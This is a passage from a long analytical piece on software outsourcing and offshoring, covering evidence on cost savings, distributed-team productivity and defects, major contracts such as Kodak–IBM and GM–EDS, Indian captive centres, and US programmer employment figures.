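Good measurements are rare. Šmite, Calefato and Wohlin (2015), in *Cost Savings in Global Software Engineering*, reviewed more than 500 papers on distributed development and found only 14 with evidence on whether companies had saved money. The results were split almost evenly. None of the papers gave enough data on salaries, staff numbers and productivity for a reader to recalculate the savings. These are some of the cases:

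| Work | Places | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote customer support at HP | US, Ireland, India | A tenth of the cost of sending an engineer |
| Further development of a payroll system | Norway, Russia | 35–40% saved |
| Projects with well-defined deliverables | US, India | 10–15% saved |
| Eighteen projects at Nokia | Finland, India, China and others | Thirteen saved money, five did not |
| Application for a telecoms carrier, first phase | Two sites in the US | "Dramatic" savings |
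| The same application, second phase | US, India | No saving |
| Improvements to a large, old banking application | Finland, Eastern Europe | No saving |
| More than 200 consumer-electronics projects at Philips | Europe, Asia | Two to three times the cost of work at one site |

The telecoms application shows the effects of outsourcing and offshoring separately. The customer saved money when the work went to another American site, but not when the next phase went to India, where wages were much lower. The review's most favourable entry lists reported savings for all 48 of its projects, with about three-fifths at 25% or more. It doesn't explain how the savings were calculated, so readers can't tell whether they account for the customers' own time.

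Savings also took a long time to appear. Šmite and van Solingen (2015), in *What's the True Hourly Cost of Offshoring?*, compared a Dutch software company's in-house team with its outsourced team in India, counting direct costs and putting numbers on people's estimates of indirect ones. It took three years for the Indian team's true hourly cost to become comparable with the Dutch team's, and five for the company to get close to breaking even. This was only one partnership, but Parkinson's figure of four years is similar. Zupnick had heard of companies that gave up after nine months because they weren't saving anything.

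### Work that depends on local knowledge

The best explanation of why some projects saved money and others did not comes from a study of a large German financial company. *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India* (Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl, 2008) compared six of the company's projects, three for new development and three for maintenance. The projects were similar in size, started at around the same time and all used Indian vendors with some staff on site. From 27 interviews, the researchers identified four activities that cost the company extra: specifying and designing the software, teaching the vendor, coordinating the work and checking it.

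They had to rate these costs from low to high because the company kept no record of the hours. One project manager admitted that nobody looked at the business case again after it was approved. If other companies were as careless, many of the savings managers reported may have been guesses.

The project with the highest extra costs replaced a current-account system that was more than 25 years old. Few people understood the old system, and it contained business rules that even the department using it no longer knew about. The company had expected the vendor to do 60% of the work, but the vendor did only 30% and the company's own staff did the rest. At that split, a vendor charging half the in-house rate would reduce the total cost by only 15%.

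Maintaining two payment programs for corporate customers was the cheapest project to manage. Most of the work consisted of standard upgrades to the operating system, database or programming language, which programmers already knew or could learn from documents. A new web portal also had fairly low extra costs, since it didn't reproduce any of the company's internal procedures. The other two maintenance projects were expensive to manage, so whether the code was new or old made little difference. The extra costs depended on how much the vendor had to learn about this particular company.

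Complexity was a poorer predictor of savings. At Nokia, four of six complex projects saved money, as did six of nine moderately complex ones and all three simple ones. A complex program can still be a good candidate if someone has written down what it should do and the requirements don't change often.

Dibbern and colleagues found little sign of the hold-up that Hart's theory would predict. The vendors' staff were willing and hard-working but often misunderstood what the company needed. The vendors came closest to opportunism in staffing, where they assigned many recent graduates to the projects and did little to stop people from leaving.

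A captive centre is unlikely to solve this problem, because new employees in India would know no more about a 25-year-old account system than a contractor's staff would. The evidence from Šmite and colleagues is consistent with this, though it covers only a small number of cases. They found no connection between savings and whether a company outsourced the work or used its own people abroad.

Tormod Svensen, a manager at DNV GL Software, said his company had once tried to offshore pure coding, but spent so much time writing specifications and verifying the results that it gained nothing. The company still had to do what Brooks called the essential part of the work, and then write it all down for the offshore programmers.

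### Split teams

Ramasubbu and Balan measured the effect of dividing a team on 42 business applications, each developed partly in India and partly in the United States. The vendor had a CMM rating of 5, the highest. Productivity was the number of function points per hour, and they measured how evenly the two sites shared the work with an index:

*dispersion = 100² − (% of effort at the first site)² − (% at the second)²*

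A 90/10 split scores 1,800 on the index, an 80/20 split 3,200 and an even split 5,000. Productivity fell by about 1% for each 1% rise in the index, after allowing for team size, reuse of old code and several other factors. Going from 90/10 to 80/20 would therefore cut productivity by about 44%, and going from 80/20 to an even split would cut the remaining productivity by about 36%. These numbers are rough because they come from only 42 projects.

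Ramasubbu and Balan thought cultural differences played little part in the loss, because nearly everyone at both sites came from the same country's workforce. People at one site often didn't know when the schedule had changed or a customer had made a new request, and managers lacked full control over the other site. More reviews and testing made up for most of the loss.

Both wages and productivity therefore favoured sending nearly all of the work to India, but a customer also needed people nearby who could learn how its business worked. At Barry-Wehmiller, up to half of the offshore workers were on site for some projects and about a tenth for others. Systems specific to the company or its industry needed the most people on site.

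Splitting work across sites also slowed it down. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) used the records of two telecoms software departments at Lucent. In one, with sites in Britain, Germany and India, a change took 5 days when everyone involved was at the same site and 12.7 days when they were at different sites. In the other, split between the United States and Ireland, the figures were 7 and 18 days. These are calendar days, so cross-site changes didn't necessarily take two and a half times as much work. They involved more people, which seems to explain much of the delay.

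### Staff turnover

Every programmer who left an offshore team took some of the customer's training with them. India's software trade association put turnover at vendors as high as 35% a year. Suppose a third of a team leaves each year and each replacement works at half speed for six months. The team then loses about 8% of its annual output, not counting the time colleagues and the customer spend on teaching. Overby allowed only 1% to 2% for turnover, which would be realistic if newcomers learned the job in about six weeks.

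One client team at the German company had to explain the same things repeatedly, although it had expected the vendor's staff to pass them on to one another. A project manager there read the CVs of almost everyone the vendor proposed, looking for people likely to stay. For the Dutch company, teaching replacements was the most important cost to control. A fixed price gave customers little protection, because their own employees had to spend time teaching.

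### Defects

Some distributed teams produced code as reliable as that of teams in one place. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009), in *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, compared parts of Windows Vista written by teams at one location with parts written by teams spread over several. The two sets of parts failed at almost the same rate after release. These were Microsoft's own engineers, so the result is better evidence about distance than about contractors. Ramasubbu and Balan found no significant direct effect of team dispersion on the number of defects customers reported before accepting a program, although their sample was too small to rule one out.

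Ramasubbu and colleagues found the opposite in 362 projects at four companies. For each additional 750 miles between team members, teams wrote about 16% more code per hour, but their code had about 26% more defects per thousand lines after delivery. Teams split unevenly between sites, such as eight people at one and two at another, were also more productive than evenly split teams but delivered more defects. Suppliers earned higher profit margins on the uneven teams. The researchers concluded that no arrangement was best for both productivity and quality, and a supplier free to choose had some reason to favour the one that left its customer with more defects. Every project had at least two sites, so the data can't show how a team in one place would have done.

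At the German company, five of the six projects delivered lower quality than the client expected. The exception was routine maintenance of the two payment programs. A high CMM rating did not prevent problems. The vendor for the web portal project had the top rating, yet the project's manager complained of having to keep track of the plan personally. The model rates an organisation's processes, and a team can follow them all and still build something the customer didn't want.

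### Upkeep over a system's lifetime

Writing a program often costs less than maintaining it. Programmers have to update it when business rules or other systems change, and they have to fix its errors. For these reasons, most of the in-house spending that Glynn estimated went to existing programs.

Suppose a system costs $1 million to write and $2 million to maintain until the company retires it, so maintenance is two-thirds of the lifetime cost. Offshoring the writing at a saving of 30% saves $300,000, or 10% of the total. If maintenance then costs 15% more because the code is harder to understand, the extra $300,000 cancels the saving. If maintenance doesn't become more expensive and the company can offshore that at a 30% saving too, it saves $900,000 in total.

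Maintenance therefore offered the larger potential savings, but companies had mixed success with it. Barry-Wehmiller's head of IT told Overby that maintaining old systems might need nobody on site, whereas Šmite and colleagues listed old systems among the work that often failed to save money. Old systems differ in how much about them is written down. At the German company, the manager responsible for one old payment system estimated that 60% of the knowledge about it was on paper and the rest was in people's heads.

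Those people were often the ones the company planned to lay off. Zupnick said some companies wanted a quick return, so they skimped on the bonuses that would have kept employees long enough to train their replacements. Those companies then lost the people who could explain the system and paid more for a handover that went wrong.

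## Companies that replaced their engineers with contractors, and those that rebuilt their teams

When a company outsources its whole computing department, the people who understand its systems often move to the supplier's payroll and keep running the same programs. The company doesn't lose their knowledge immediately, but it can now direct them only through a contract, and the supplier decides where they work next.

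### The steps of a handover

The company and its supplier first list what the supplier will take over. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Value of Selective IT Sourcing* describes companies that transferred their IT employees, facilities, hardware leases and software licences to vendors for seven to ten years. The papers of Digital Equipment, a computer maker, contain one such list. Digital agreed to transfer 68 employees it had taken on from Kodak to the telecoms manufacturer Northern Telecom, along with equipment, stock, records and maintenance contracts. Northern Telecom would be the employees' third employer, presumably for much the same work. It would pay $15.9 million for the assets, with no warranty on their condition.

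Most outsourcing arrangements don't transfer any employees. *Information Technology Sourcing Research* (Willcocks, Lacity and Cullen, 2007) cites a survey of 235 Australian organisations in which only 27% of arrangements did. In the same survey, 72% of respondents outsourced to get services they didn't have in-house, so the work often displaced nobody.

The contract then sets service levels, which define how well the supplier has to perform. It might require the order system to run 99.5% of the time, which allows 3.6 hours of failure in a 30-day month, and give the customer a discount if the supplier does worse. Targets like this suit a data centre because both sides can measure them. It's harder to set useful targets for programming, because a supplier can respond to every request within the agreed four hours and still deliver changes that don't help the people who asked for them.

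The contract also sets a price for an expected amount of work, and customers often ran into trouble when they needed more work or different work. Willcocks and colleagues list the common complaints of companies that had outsourced more than 80% of their IT budget. These companies paid extra when their users needed more computing, and for services they had thought the contract included. Even minor changes in the business or the technology could lead to new charges, and some customers had to pay to transfer software licences to the supplier.

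A fixed price could become a bad deal for the customer within two or three years. Suppose a customer agrees to pay $10 million a year for ten years to have its computers run, and the market price of that service falls by 15% a year as hardware gets cheaper. After three years, a new customer would pay $6.1 million a year for the same service, while the original customer would still be paying $10 million and would have to go through another handover to leave.

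The loss of knowledge comes more slowly. The supplier may move its best people to a newer client, and Willcocks and colleagues list patchy staffing among the causes of worsening service. They advise customers to keep enough people to do four jobs: setting strategy, working out what the business needs, controlling the technical design and managing suppliers. These jobs are close to the work Brooks called essential.

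When the contract ends, the company can extend it, switch to another supplier or take the work back in-house, which is called backsourcing. Switching or backsourcing will be hard if the company has kept nobody who understands its systems.

### Kodak and its imitators

On 25 July 1989, Eastman Kodak announced that IBM would design, build and run a new data centre for it. UPI (1989) reported that IBM would own the centre and offer jobs to about 275 employees in Kodak's information processing operations. The day before, Kodak had announced a $225 million charge for job cuts and restructuring. A spokesman said the company wasn't looking at any layoffs in the move to IBM.

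IBM was one of Kodak's three suppliers. Rochester Business Journal's *Outsourcers eye chance to win Kodak IT contract* (2003) put the total at $250 million over ten years and described Kodak as the first major American corporation to outsource its information systems without being in significant financial distress. A company short of cash might sell its computers to raise money, but Kodak apparently thought an outside firm would do the job better or for less.

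Continental Bank, General Dynamics, Continental Airlines and National Car Rental dismantled their IT departments. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the outsourcing business grew from $4 billion in 1989 to nearly $40 billion by the mid-1990s, though another estimate for 1995 was almost twice as high.

Did these companies copy Kodak? Economists and marketing researchers study imitation with a diffusion model. If *m* companies will eventually outsource and *N* have already done so, the number that do so in the next period is

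*(p + qN) × (m − N)*

The term *p* stands for influences from outside the group, such as vendors' sales staff and the trade press, and is zero if companies only copy one another. The term *qN* stands for imitation, which grows as more companies outsource. If companies pay no attention to one another, *q* is zero.

Loh and Venkatraman (1992), in *Diffusion of information technology outsourcing*, concluded that imitation had driven the spread of outsourcing and that Kodak's decision to outsource was a turning point, which they called the Kodak effect. A later study, *Diffusion of Information Systems Outsourcing*, tested similar models on 175 firms that outsourced between January 1985 and January 1995. It found no evidence of a Kodak effect, and the model that fitted best combined imitation with outside influences. The later result is probably more reliable because the study had several more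 years of data. Companies may well have copied one another even without a Kodak effect.

They also had other reasons to outsource around the same time. MIT Sloan Management Review mentions the recession, a fashion for focusing on "core competences" and executives' doubts about what they got for their IT spending. The chief executive of one American conglomerate complained that all he saw was a cheque he had to write each year.

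In 2003, fourteen years after the arrangement was announced, IBM was still running Kodak's internal systems under a contract due to expire in 2005. Kodak was preparing to take bids from other suppliers. IBM had faced competition for the renewal once before and had evidently kept the work. Kodak's willingness to invite bids suggests that it was not trapped in the contract, since a trapped customer would have little reason to do so.

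### JPMorgan Chase and IBM

In December 2002, JPMorgan Chase signed what was then the largest outsourcing contract in financial services. The bank would pay IBM $5 billion to run much of the bank's technology for seven years, and about 4,000 employees and contractors would move to IBM. According to the computing magazine Baseline, the bank's vice chairman, Thomas Ketchum, said the arrangement would speed up innovation and cut costs.

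JPMorgan cancelled its outsourcing contract with IBM in September 2004, 21 months after it took effect. Datamation's *IBM Loses JPMorgan Outsourcing Deal* reported that the data centres, help desks, networks and 4,000 people would return to the bank from January 2005. The work was mostly running computers, so the case is only indirect evidence about programmers.

In those 21 months the bank had merged with Bank One, announcing the deal in January 2004 and completing it on 1 July (JPMorgan Chase, *Thriving in Columbus*, 2024). The bank said the merged company had the tools, processes and scale to run its own infrastructure. This is plausible, because a bigger bank can spread the fixed costs of data centres and specialists over more business. Bank One was also known for consolidating data centres and had eliminated thousands of applications.

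The merger also brought a new president, Jamie Dimon. McDougall (2004) wrote in *Chase Cancels IBM Outsourcing Deal, True To Its President's Form* that Dimon believed technology was better done in-house. As chief executive of Bank One, he had already scrapped a $2 billion contract with IBM and AT&T. Bank One had signed the well-publicized contract, called "Technology One", in 1998, and it lasted four years.

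Both cancellations involved the same manager, which suggests that his opinion mattered a great deal. But both also involved IBM as the supplier, so dissatisfaction with IBM could also explain them. Finextra's *JPMorgan Chase's excessive tech spending killed IBM outsourcing deal* reports a third explanation from the consultancy Strassmann, which concluded from its own analysis that the bank had been massively overspending on technology.

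The cancellation did not seem to hurt IBM much. insideARM's *J.P. Morgan Cancels IBM Outsourcing Deal* reported that IBM told the US Securities and Exchange Commission it would raise the company's 2005 earnings per share. Perhaps the contract wasn't yet profitable, since a supplier has to take on thousands of people before it can save anything. If savings would have taken as long as they did for the Dutch company with a team in India, 21 months was too early for either side to know whether the arrangement worked.

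### General Motors

General Motors (GM) acquired EDS, a large services firm, in 1984 and used it to run GM's computing. GM spun EDS off in 1996 but stayed on as a customer, so its internal supplier became an external one. Hewlett-Packard (HP) bought EDS in 2008 for $13.9 billion.

By 2012, outside companies did 90% of GM's IT work, including software development. Friedman Real Estate put the cost at about $3 billion a year. Only about 1,500 of the roughly 10,000 people who worked on GM's systems were GM employees, according to Gardner Web's *GM Aims to Absorb Most of Its IT Work*.

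*General Motors wants to be the '$150 billion startup'* (Levin, 2013) traced GM's decision to bring IT work in-house to the failure of a crucial company computer in 2011. Dan Akerson, the chief executive, was appalled, and shocked to realise how much responsibility GM had given to vendors. In February 2012 he hired Randy Mott from HP as chief information officer, and in July Mott announced that GM would do 90% of its IT work itself within five years.

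It is hard for a company to recruit thousands of people who understand its old systems, so in October 2012 GM agreed to hire 3,000 HP employees who already worked on its projects, as Krisher (2012) reported for the Associated Press. If roughly 8,500 outside staff had been working on GM's systems, more than a third of them would be moving to GM. The hires were part of a plan to recruit 10,000 programmers and software experts over three to five years and open four new IT centres.

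As well as bringing the work back in-house, Mott planned to cut GM's data centres from 23 to two and the number of software applications by 40%. These cuts make it hard to separate the benefit of backsourcing from that of the reorganisation. GM might have saved a lot by closing 21 data centres, whoever ran the remaining two. But a supplier that earned money from each centre and application would have had less reason to propose cutting them.

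Observers at the time liked GM's insourcing plan but didn't expect many companies to copy it. Toni Somers, a professor of information systems management, said in Henderson's *IT insourcing earns GM praise, but no trend expected* that many companies had outsourced because it was "the thing to do". She thought small companies with small IT staffs still had good reason to outsource some of the work.

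GM has since cut jobs from the team it rebuilt. In May 2026 it began laying off 500 to 600 IT employees, according to Bloomberg's *GM to Cut Hundreds of White Collar Workers in IT Overhaul* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that most of them worked in Austin, Texas, and Warren, Michigan, which SCL's *Is Insourcing the New Outsourcing?* had noted at the time were the first two places GM chose for its new centres in 2012. The cuts equal 5% or 6% of the 10,000 people GM had planned to hire. Bloomberg reported that GM wanted to lower costs and make room for staff with other technical skills, which is different from sending the work back to contractors.

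### Why companies take work back

The reported reasons for cancelling these contracts have little to do with the price of the work, so a cancellation doesn't necessarily mean the contract failed.

| Customer | Supplier and value | What happened | Reported reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak, 1989 | IBM and two others, $250 million over ten years | IBM still had the work in 2003 | |
| Bank One, 1998 | IBM and AT&T, $2 billion | Cancelled in 2002 | A chief executive who preferred in-house technology |
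| JPMorgan Chase, 2002 | IBM, $5 billion over seven years | Cancelled in 2004 | Merger with Bank One, and the same executive |
| General Motors, 1984 | EDS, later part of HP; by 2012 about $3 billion a year to all vendors | Most work to move in-house from 2012 | A computer breakdown, then a new chief information officer |

GM is the most plausible case of poor performance, because the breakdown happened before the new manager arrived. Even so, Akerson's complaint was partly about dependence. A computer in GM's own data centre could have failed too, but GM would have had its own people to repair it and explain what had gone wrong.

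The merger and the new managers are enough to explain why JPMorgan Chase cancelled its contract with IBM. Bank One's people had run their own systems since 2002, and after July 2004 they had authority over a contract that others had negotiated. They might have cancelled it even if IBM had performed perfectly. The Dutch bank ABN Amro also changed owners during an outsourcing contract. In 2005 it signed a five-year, $2.2 billion deal with IBM and four other companies. The Christian Science Monitor's *Business & Finance* reported that the deal covered software development and would lead to 1,500 layoffs. Three other banks bought ABN Amro in 2007 and broke it up, so we can't tell from the full five years whether the original plan was good.

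Companies also take work back because it has become more important to them. Willcocks and colleagues describe a company that outsourced the design and hosting of its website in 1995, when the site was only a marketing tool. Later the company wanted to sell goods and serve customers online, and the outsourcing relationship hindered this. It ended the contract at a significant cost and brought the work in-house. The supplier may have done everything it agreed to do in 1995, but, as with Hart's power plant and coal mine, the contract didn't cover what later became important.

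We don't have a reliable figure for how often companies backsource. Large cancellations make the news, but a small company can let a contract expire and hire two programmers without announcing it. The famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how common backsourcing is, and probably also to why companies do it, since mergers and management changes are more public at large companies.

### Captive centres

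A company can also take back control while keeping the jobs offshore, by setting up a captive centre where it employs the engineers itself. It also keeps the contractor's margin, which by Overby's figures was about half of what customers paid for work done in India. But it has to pay for offices, managers and recruitment, so it needs enough work to keep many people busy.

India has far more of these centres than it had five years ago:

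| Financial year | Centres | Staff | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 1,600 | 1.7 million | $61.4 billion |
| 2026 | 2,117 | 2.36 million | $98.4 billion |

The 2026 figures are estimates from the *GCC Landscape Report 2026* (2026) by Nasscom, India's software trade association, and Zinnov, a consultancy. The 2021 figures are from International Business Times India's *Nasscom Warns H-1B Fee Hike Could Impact US Innovation, Jobs*. Revenue grew by nearly 10% a year. Agarwal (2026) pointed out in *The big boom* that Nasscom had expected it to reach $100 billion only in 2030.

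The $98.4 billion in revenue is closer to what parent companies spend in India than to sales in a market, because a captive centre mostly bills its own parent. Revenue per employee was about $42,000, up from $36,000 in 2021. The staff include many people who aren't programmers, such as the securities analysts JP Morgan Chase employed in India.

The centres added about 660,000 people in five years, but that growth doesn't show whether they took this work from contractors. Some of the jobs may have replaced contractors in India, some may have replaced employees in the parent company's home country, and others may be for work that nobody did before. To tell whether a centre replaced contractors, we would need to see whether the company's payments to them fell as the centre hired people.

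Individual cases suggest that companies often use contractors alongside captive centres, which they own themselves. Willcocks and colleagues describe an American financial services firm that in 2005 had captive centres in Manila and Mumbai and worked with 14 Indian suppliers through joint ventures and contracts. The firm could expand quickly when demand for refinancing jumped and cut back at once when the boom ended. Contractors help with this because a customer can reduce a contract more easily than it can lay off its own staff.

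Some contractors are paid to help set up captive centres, even though the growth of these centres threatens their business. In one arrangement Nasscom-Zinnov describes, a vendor builds a centre, runs it for a while and then transfers it to the client. The vendor earns fees at the start but loses the work at the end, much as HP lost 3,000 people to GM. Other clients keep the vendor as a partner or own the centre from the first day.

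### Success rates

Lacity and Willcocks spent more than a decade asking companies about their decisions on outsourcing IT. They compared what each company had expected with what it got, and sorted the decisions by how much of the IT budget went to outside suppliers.

| Decision | Share of budget outsourced | Successful, by 1995 | Successful, by 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective outsourcing | 20% to 80% | 85% | 77% |
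| In-house | Less than 20% | 67% | 76% |

Early results were poor for total outsourcing, where more than 80% of the budget went to outside providers. In MIT Sloan Management Review, researchers counted only two successes. It was too soon to determine the financial outcome of seven other decisions, but participants in those were already reporting unexpected fees and hidden costs.

Many people concluded from this research that companies should outsource selectively. The 1995 figures support that advice, but by 2001 the difference between selective outsourcing and staying in-house was one percentage point. The later research was also fairly small for comparing several types of decision. *Global Information Technology Outsourcing* lists 116 decisions at 76 organisations.

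The in-house figures include only companies that had considered outside offers before staying in-house. Willcocks and colleagues attribute much of these teams' success to the threat of outsourcing, which gave internal managers the power to make changes they couldn't make before. With that power, they often had lower costs than a supplier, because they didn't have to advertise or earn a profit. We can't assume that teams whose managers never asked for a rival bid did equally well.

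When success is measured against expectations, a company that hoped to save 40% and saved 25% counts as a failure, while one that hoped to save 10% and saved 12% counts as a success. Some of the improvement among in-house decisions may therefore have come from managers learning to expect less.

However, Willcocks and colleagues cite two studies that found selective outsourcing no more successful than other kinds. Lacity and Willcocks had found that contracts of less than four years saved more money, but one of the two studies found the reverse. Researchers disagree despite a lot of research. Lacity, Yan and Khan assembled 1,170 findings on outsourcing decisions and their outcomes, published up to the end of 2014. But researchers define success differently, and some count an arrangement as outsourcing only if the company used to do the work itself.

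### What investors expected

Share prices offer a measure that doesn't depend on managers' opinions. Loh and Venkatraman (1992), in *Stock Market Reaction to Information Technology Outsourcing*, studied 58 announcements by American companies. For each one, they used 201 earlier trading days to estimate how the company's shares normally moved with the market. They then calculated

*abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)*

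where *α* and *β* describe the normal relationship. If a share has a *β* of 1.2 and an *α* of zero, and the market rises by 1%, we expect the share to rise by 1.2%. If it rises by 2.5% after an outsourcing announcement, the abnormal return is 1.3%.

The average abnormal return, added up over the days around the announcement, ranged from 0.08% to 1.78%, depending on the number of days included. The two-day result was not statistically significant, but the results for longer periods were. IBM, which sold outsourcing, supported the study through its Advanced Business Institute.

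Investors reacted more favourably to outsourcing when the company was smaller, had high costs or was performing badly. They seem to have seen it as a sign that a weak company was finally dealing with its costs. In a later paper, *The Market's Perception of the Transactional Risks of Information Technology Outsourcing Announcements*, Kim, Oh and Gallivan attributed bad reactions to features that made a deal look risky.

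*Outsourcing Contracts and Equity Prices* examined the 100 largest outsourcing deals implemented between 1996 and 2005. It compared customers' long-term stock returns, which reflect more than investors' initial hopes, with those of similar firms in the same industry that hadn't outsourced. Customers with fixed-price contracts did better than those firms. Variable-price contracts, which companies tend to use for complex work with uncertain requirements, benefited customers who had outsourced before and already knew the vendor. Companies that outsourced complex work without such experience lost a significant amount of shareholder value, as did companies that kept simple work in-house.

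This fits the results of the German financial company's offshore projects. It also suggests that keeping the wrong engineers could hurt a company, as could letting the right ones go.

### Whether outsourcers fell behind their rivals

A simple comparison of companies that outsourced with companies that didn't would probably make outsourcing look bad. *Determinants of Information Technology Outsourcing* (Loh and Venkatraman, 1992) examined 55 major American corporations and found that those with higher business costs outsourced more of their IT. Companies with high costs are more likely to do badly whether or not they outsource.

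This can have a large effect. Suppose 100 weak companies grow by 2% a year, 100 strong ones grow by 6%, and outsourcing has no effect on growth. If 80 of the weak companies outsource and only 20 of the strong ones do, the outsourcers will grow by 2.8% on average and the others by 5.2%. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that outsourcing had cut growth almost in half.

*Outsourcing Contracts and Equity Prices* compared each outsourcer with a similar firm, which removes part of the problem. But firms in the same industry can still differ in ways that are hard to measure, such as how well their managers understand their own systems. Managers who understand them can write a clear specification and get a fixed price, and they may also run the rest of the company well. Some of the good returns on fixed-price contracts could therefore come from good management rather than from the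 type of contract.

People who argue that outsourcing ruins companies most often cite Kodak. Photoxels' *A Kodak Moment* summarises an argument by Robert Plant, published by Harvard Business Review. Plant blamed chief information officer Katherine Hudson's decision to outsource Kodak's IT. In his account, the company lost key people and much of its institutional memory, and its technology staff lost their say just as digital photography was emerging.

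Kodak's 1989 outsourcing contract with IBM was for data centres, and the staff who moved ran the company's internal computing. The timing gives Plant's argument some appeal, because digital cameras later destroyed most of Kodak's film business, but Plant would have to show that these staff would otherwise have influenced what cameras Kodak made. Kodak had also said it would offer them jobs at IBM rather than lay them off, although some may have left later.

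Kodak's business did not decline right away either. The Los Angeles Times (1991) described its film and photographic business as relatively healthy in 1990, the year after the announcement, with operating earnings of $1.6 billion on sales of $7.1 billion. An analyst it quoted was already worried about competition and about silver-based film becoming obsolete. That threat would have existed even if Kodak had kept all 275 people. To blame the outsourcing, we would need to compare Kodak with film companies that faced the same change in technology but kept their own IT departments.

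## What offshoring did to programmers' jobs

Kodak offered its computing staff jobs at IBM, but American programmers whose work went to Bangalore usually couldn't move there with it. In the early 2000s, many people expected millions of Americans to lose their jobs to offshoring.

### Forecasts of offshoring

The consultancy Forrester Research made the most widely quoted forecast. It predicted that 3.3 million US service jobs, later revised to 3.4 million, would move abroad by 2015. That was about 2.4% of a workforce of 140 million, and the forecast covered all services, not just programming.

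In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of US jobs were or would become "potentially offshorable" within a decade or two, if communications technology kept improving at its normal pace. He did not forecast how many would actually move, except to say that it would be only a fraction of these jobs. He pointed out that the United States still had millions of manufacturing jobs after decades of offshoring.

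Blinder and his assistant went through 817 occupations in O*NET, a database of job descriptions developed for the US Department of Labor. They asked up to three questions about each one. Does the worker have to be at a particular place in the United States? If not, does she have to be near the rest of her work unit? If she does, does the whole unit have to be in the United States? The answers put every occupation in one of four groups:

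| Group | Where the work has to happen | Index | Jobs in 2004 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | Anywhere | 76–100 | 8.2 million | Programmers, data entry keyers |
| Offshorable | With the work unit, which can move abroad | 51–75 | 20.7 million | Software engineers, most factory workers |
| Non-offshorable | With the work unit, which has to stay | 26–50 | 8.8 million | Shipping clerks, radio announcers |
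| Highly non-offshorable | At a particular place in the US | 0–25 | 92.6 million | Doctors, taxi drivers |

The first two groups make up 22% of all jobs, and all three make up 29%. Within these three groups, Blinder ranked occupations by how much they depended on personal contact, with higher scores for jobs that were easier to move offshore. Computer programmers, with 389,090 jobs, tied with data entry keyers for the top score of 100. Systems analysts scored 93 and software engineers 74. The index is only a ranking, so a score of 100 doesn't mean that a job is certain to move, or that it is a third more likely to move than one with a score of 74.

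Blinder acknowledged that these rankings were matters of judgement. He hired a human resources professional to rate the same occupations independently, and they agreed on whether a job could move at all for 587 of the 799. For the 202 occupations that both thought could move, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.38. A formula that used O*NET's numerical ratings did worse and placed telemarketers among the hardest jobs to move. But programmers' high position didn't depend on Blinder's opinion. Another economist, Lori Kletzer, had measured how geographically concentrated each occupation was within the United States, and programmers were near the top of her list too, just ahead of lawyers and judges.

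Blinder also found that the most exposed occupations, those with an index of 86 or more, paid about 14% less in 2004 than their workers' education would predict. Since few service jobs had moved by then, he suggested that the threat of foreign competition might already be holding wages down. But he had wages for only one year, and these occupations may have paid less before anyone could send the work abroad.

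### The ACM's estimate and its critics

Estimates of how many jobs had already moved were no more precise. In 2006 Aspray and colleagues put the annual loss from offshoring at 2% to 3% of the American IT workforce, which they considered small compared with the number of jobs the US economy creates and destroys every year. They also wrote that there were more IT jobs than at the height of the dot-com boom.

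At a rate of 2.5% a year, offshoring would move about 22 of every 100 existing jobs abroad within ten years. Total employment can still grow if employers add enough new jobs. If 100 jobs become 103 in a year when 2.5 move abroad, employers must have added at least 5.5 others. But the people who lost their jobs may not get the new ones, especially if those require different skills or are in another city.

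Aspray and colleagues said almost all available estimates came from consulting firms and needed scrutiny. They treated one estimate, that 12 to 14 million jobs were vulnerable, as an upper limit at best. Ron Hira, a professor of public policy who had briefed them and reviewed one of their chapters, told the San Francisco Chronicle he found it strange that they admitted there was no good data but were still so optimistic. His criticism seems fair, because their comparison with job growth would have looked much less reassuring if the true rate of job loss had been 5%.

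Norman Matloff, a computer science professor and a well-known critic of visa programmes for foreign workers, was much harsher. Matloff (2006), in *self-serving study reaches preordained conclusions*, accused the ACM of trying to reverse a fall in computer science enrolment, which threatened university departments' budgets. An interest in the result doesn't make the numbers wrong, but he also had specific objections to them:

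- The comparison with the boom used 1999 as its base year, although employment peaked in 2000 and 2001, at a level he put about 30% higher.
- The total included computer support jobs, which he considered unsuitable for computer science graduates.
- Software engineering jobs had risen by 50% since 1999, but programming jobs had fallen by almost the same number. Matloff thought that employers had simply given programmers a new title.
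- The figures didn't show how many of the jobs had gone to foreign workers on temporary visas.

Another set of official figures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time*, gives some support to his objection to the base year. Computer and mathematical occupations had 3.05 million full-time employees in 2000 and 2.79 million in 2004, a fall of 8%. By this measure, employment hadn't recovered from the crash when the ACM said it was higher than ever.

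### Programmers and software developers in the official figures

The same survey has separate figures for programmers and software developers, so we can test Matloff's claim about job titles. The table shows full-time employees.

| Year | Programmers | Software developers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 689,000 | 707,000 | 1,396,000 |
| 2001 | 631,000 | 711,000 | 1,342,000 |
| 2002 | 568,000 | 674,000 | 1,242,000 |
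| 2003 | 492,000 | 701,000 | 1,193,000 |
| 2004 | 516,000 | 757,000 | 1,273,000 |

Between 2000 and 2004, the number of programmers fell by 173,000, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 50,000 more developers. Together, the two occupations lost 123,000 jobs, or about 9%. Changes in job title can therefore explain part of the fall in programmer jobs, but probably not most of it unless many programmers moved into other categories, such as systems analyst.

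The totals don't show how many of these jobs were lost to offshoring, because they don't distinguish jobs that moved to India from jobs that disappeared with failed start-ups. At the ACM's rate, offshoring would have removed between 110,000 and 170,000 jobs from the two occupations over four years, enough to account for the whole decline. But the dot-com crash happened in the same years, and many of the companies that closed had employed programmers.

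The later figures make offshoring look less important. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 431,000 full-time programmers in 2009 and 422,000 in 2022, a small change over 13 years in which Indian suppliers and captive centres kept growing. The number then fell to 352,000 in 2025. Fortune (2025) correctly reported that programming jobs had fallen to about half of their early-2000s peak of more than 700,000, but about three-quarters of the fall since 2000 had happened by 2009.

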